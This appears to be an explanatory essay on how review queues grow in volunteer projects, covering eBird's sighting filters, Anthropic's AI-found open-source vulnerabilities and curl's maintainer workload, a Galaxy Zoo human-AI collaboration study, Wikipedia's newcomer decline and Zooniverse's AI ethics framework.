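eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, collects bird sightings from the public and uses automated filters to limit how many people have to check. According to eBird's guide to its review process, volunteers with local knowledge set the highest count they would expect for each species at each time of year. In Lubbock County, Texas, for example, the filter flags any report of more than ten Chihuahuan ravens, or of more than 50 horned larks in June. eBird hides a flagged sighting from the public until a volunteer reviewer has accepted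 it.

The filters save reviewers a lot of work. Kelling (2018), in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, reported that more than 1,300 volunteers had reviewed almost 23 million observations since 2002, fewer than 5% of the half a billion that eBird had collected. This took over 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds per observation. The volunteers accepted 57% of the observations they reviewed. The other 43% included both mistakes and observations with too little evidence to confirm. The filters' flags were still much more useful than those in the previous section's worked example, where only 3% pointed to a real error.

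The main weakness is that the filter misses plausible mistakes, such as reporting one common bird as another. Experienced users can flag misidentified photos and recordings, but they can't check a sighting that has neither.

eBird had 2 billion observations by January 2026 (Birding Wire, 2026). Reviewing the extra 1.5 billion at the same rate and speed as before would have taken people another 570,000 hours, which is three times as much work as in the first 16 years, in half the time.

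Total hours also don't show local shortages, which can occur because a reviewer needs to know the birds of a particular area. Some regions have only one or two reviewers. A post to a Colorado birding group, *Birding, eBird and eBird review(ers)*, mentions queues "sometimes in the thousands". In a 2022 email exchange with Beatty, the eBird reviewer David Suddjian wrote that queues can get this long where nobody is actively reviewing, and that users cannot easily tell whether a reviewer rejected their record or never looked at it.

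eBird's review page shows the newest records first by default. In the simple queue model, changing the order does not change the average wait, but it does change who waits. If a region has too few reviewers, newest-first order gives some recent sightings a quick answer while older ones may wait for years. New filters can add to the backlog too, because eBird runs all of a region's earlier records through each updated filter.

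More precise filters can shorten the queue without letting more mistakes through. According to Virginia DWR, the state's wildlife agency, Virginia had about 20 regional eBird filters in 2015, and Bielawski, a civil engineer who works on the filters, wanted separate ones for smaller areas. Filters that account for elevation could also reduce false flags in the Blue Ridge Mountains, where the birds on a ridge may differ from those in the valley below.

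### When AI finds things faster than people can check them

AI can also create a backlog by making the first stage of a job easier. It now finds security flaws in software faster than people can check them, and attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms then try to reproduce many of the findings, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for all of them. Anthropic (2026) gives the following counts for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard.

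| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

People had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report.

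The second queue, of reports waiting for maintainers, is growing too. On 22 May the same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to a copy of its text published by Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The number of reports without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports were wrong and needed only a rejection, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing.

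Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a harsher assessment by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, Garrity counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The ledger seems to undercount fixes, since Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 on the same date, but even 629 is only about an eighth of the flaws reported.

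Waiting also wastes work. Between early September and early November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity argues that the longer a finding sits in the queue, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw first.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a scanner for projects that want regular checks. Maintainers who use it assess the findings themselves, which avoids the wait for an outside firm but gives them more to review.

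### How curl's maintainers responded

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A team of seven experienced maintainers handled them. Assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person, though most reports did not describe a real security problem.

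By October 2026, curl was receiving about ten reports a day during one busy period, roughly 20 times the earlier rate (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Stenberg, curl's lead developer, spent most of that week sorting, fixing and rejecting them.

curl's experience also shows why a high confirmation rate at one stage may not save work at the next. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed. But when curl published 34 of the reports it had received from Anthropic, its maintainers had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. The two figures measure different things. The firms count a real bug even if the maintainer will probably never fix it, and they may not have reviewed all of curl's reports. curl's maintainers ask whether a flaw could hurt anyone. Stenberg complains that AI often finds trouble in strange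 combinations of options that no real application would use.

The project has tried several ways of reducing the load:

- More reviewers. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past reports could quickly be placed below high severity. A follow-up post, Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), explains how outsiders can find reports that need an opinion and challenge the maintainers' decisions.
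- Slower arrivals. Each contributor may now have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI.
- Stricter standards. Stenberg intends to reject more reports of flaws that harm no users.

Stenberg acknowledges that public handling doesn't reduce the work each report needs. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix is available. The maintainers also considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. They decided against it because the international system for cataloguing flaws has an appeals process, through which someone else could register a real flaw they had ignored.

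Maintainers may soon have less time as well. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. If attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, a shorter window may lead maintainers to protect users sooner. But a shorter deadline doesn't give a project more reviewers, so an overloaded project can meet it only by neglecting other work or checking less carefully.

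### Keeping volunteers

Capacity is fixed in the queue formula, but in a volunteer project it depends on how many people come back. Most volunteers make only a few contributions before leaving, and a small number do far more than the rest. If a few of the most active volunteers leave, the project can lose much of its capacity even though its membership barely shrinks.

*A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* (Gal, Segal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether working alongside AI would change how much people did. The research team, which included people from Microsoft, ran the study on Galaxy Zoo for 116 days in 2019 with about 5,000 volunteers. New volunteers could choose the classic version, which showed galaxies in sequence, or an enhanced version, in which a neural network classified each galaxy first and prioritized those with uncertain classifications.

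The researchers randomly divided the people who chose the enhanced version into five groups. At the start of each session, four groups each saw a different message about working with AI, and the fifth saw none. The most effective message said that computers were handling the easy galaxies and added, "We need you to classify the hard ones!"

| Group | Classifications per person | Sessions per person |
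|---|---|---|
| Classic version | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Enhanced version, no message | 36.0 | 3.1 |
| Enhanced version, "hard ones" message | 46.4 | 4.1 |

People in the enhanced groups made more classifications because they returned more often. The number they made per session did not differ significantly from the classic group's. They also spent longer on each galaxy. Their answers matched those Galaxy Zoo volunteers had given a year earlier about as well as the classic group's did, so working more did not seem to make them careless.

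Much of the difference between the two versions may come from differences between the people who chose them. When Gal and colleagues compared people who behaved similarly within a session, the enhanced version without a message no longer had a statistically significant advantage in the number of sessions, but the group with the "hard ones" message still did. This matching could not account for motivation, and people curious about AI may be more enthusiastic volunteers.

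The comparison between messages is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. People who saw the "hard ones" message made 29% more classifications than those who saw none. This figure may still be somewhat too high because the study excluded people who opted out of the messages. Only people in the message groups could opt out, and those who did may have been less committed. The study also excluded 84 exceptionally active volunteers, so it does not show how the message affects the people a project depends on most.

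The experiment put hard galaxies first without removing the easy ones. Zooniverse warns in its AI Ethics Framework that giving all the easy tasks to machines may limit who can take part, unless newcomers have some other way to learn. Results from Gravity Spy suggest that this risk is real, since beginners who had to learn every class of glitch at once were much less accurate than those trained gradually. A project may therefore need to keep some easy items for people even when a program could handle them, and count the extra time as training for future reviewers.

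Fortson and colleagues argue that volunteers also need personal feedback to stay and improve. Giving that feedback can take reviewers' time away from review. For example, eBird strongly recommends that reviewers write to observers about doubtful records, but some reviewers already have thousands of records waiting. When the answer is already known, automatic messages avoid this conflict, like those Space Warps showed after each test image.

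### Wikipedia's lost newcomers

Automation that saves reviewers time can also reduce the number of future reviewers. As Wikipedia grew, its editors came to rely on programs such as ClueBot NG and on tools that let a person undo a suspicious edit with a click. The number of active editors on the English-language edition peaked in 2007 and then declined for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) linked this decline to how the site treated newcomers.

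Researchers who assessed newcomers' early edits to Wikipedia found that the share of newcomers making useful or well-meant contributions had not fallen during the site's years of decline. But Wikipedia was rejecting more of these newcomers' contributions than before, increasingly with automated tools, and those who had an edit rejected were less likely to stay. Experienced editors had also become more resistant to changing the site's rules, especially when newer editors proposed the changes.

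Suppose a project has 100 reviewers and a fifth of them leave each year. It attracts 1,000 newcomers a year, and 2% of them become reviewers, so 20 new reviewers replace the 20 who leave. If harsher checking drives newcomers away and halves that share to 1%, ten new reviewers join each year. The number of reviewers will then shrink towards 50, the point at which ten also leave each year. The decline takes several years, so the project may benefit from the time that automation saves long before anyone notices the shortage of reviewers.

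The study makes it less likely that a drop in the quality of newcomers caused Wikipedia's decline, but other explanations remain. By 2007 the site already covered many familiar subjects, which left newcomers fewer easy articles to write. Other websites were also competing for people's time. Halfaker and colleagues accounted for the quality of edits, but they could not reject edits at random to see who left. People whose edits were rejected may have differed in other ways that made them more likely to leave anyway.

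### What volunteers asked of Zooniverse

Volunteers may also leave because they object to how a project uses AI. Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025) reports that people on its message boards had raised concerns about ownership, agency, transparency and trust. According to Burgess and Blickhan, volunteers in the surveys Zooniverse then ran worried most about data quality, but also mentioned privacy and AI's effect on the environment. Volunteers' attitudes ranged from excitement to outright mistrust, so no single policy on AI would have satisfied everyone.

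The framework that Zooniverse launched in September 2026 relies mainly on disclosure and choice:

- A project must indicate on its home page whether it uses AI, and explain how and why on its "About" page. Saying only that the results will train a model is not enough.
- Teams should label tasks that involve AI separately from those that don't, so that volunteers can choose between them.
- Teams must disclose any AI-generated content on the page where it appears.
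- If volunteers check a machine's output, the team should consider giving them the context. Someone who is correcting a single transcribed word, for example, could have a link to the full document.
- Teams that train a model should tell volunteers how well it is working and give them a way to respond.
- Volunteers may not use outside tools such as ChatGPT for their classifications unless a project explicitly allows it.

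Zooniverse now considers these points when it reviews a project before launch. It has much less control over how the results are used. Projects normally have to publish their classifications within about two years of launch, and Zooniverse acknowledges that others may then use them for different purposes. A volunteer who avoids every project that uses AI could therefore still help train a company's model.

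Letting people choose whether to work with AI could also leave too few of them to check its output. In the 2019 Galaxy Zoo study, about four in five volunteers picked the version with AI. But they chose before generative AI became widespread, and the AI in the study only sorted galaxies. Fewer people might agree to correct AI-written text today.
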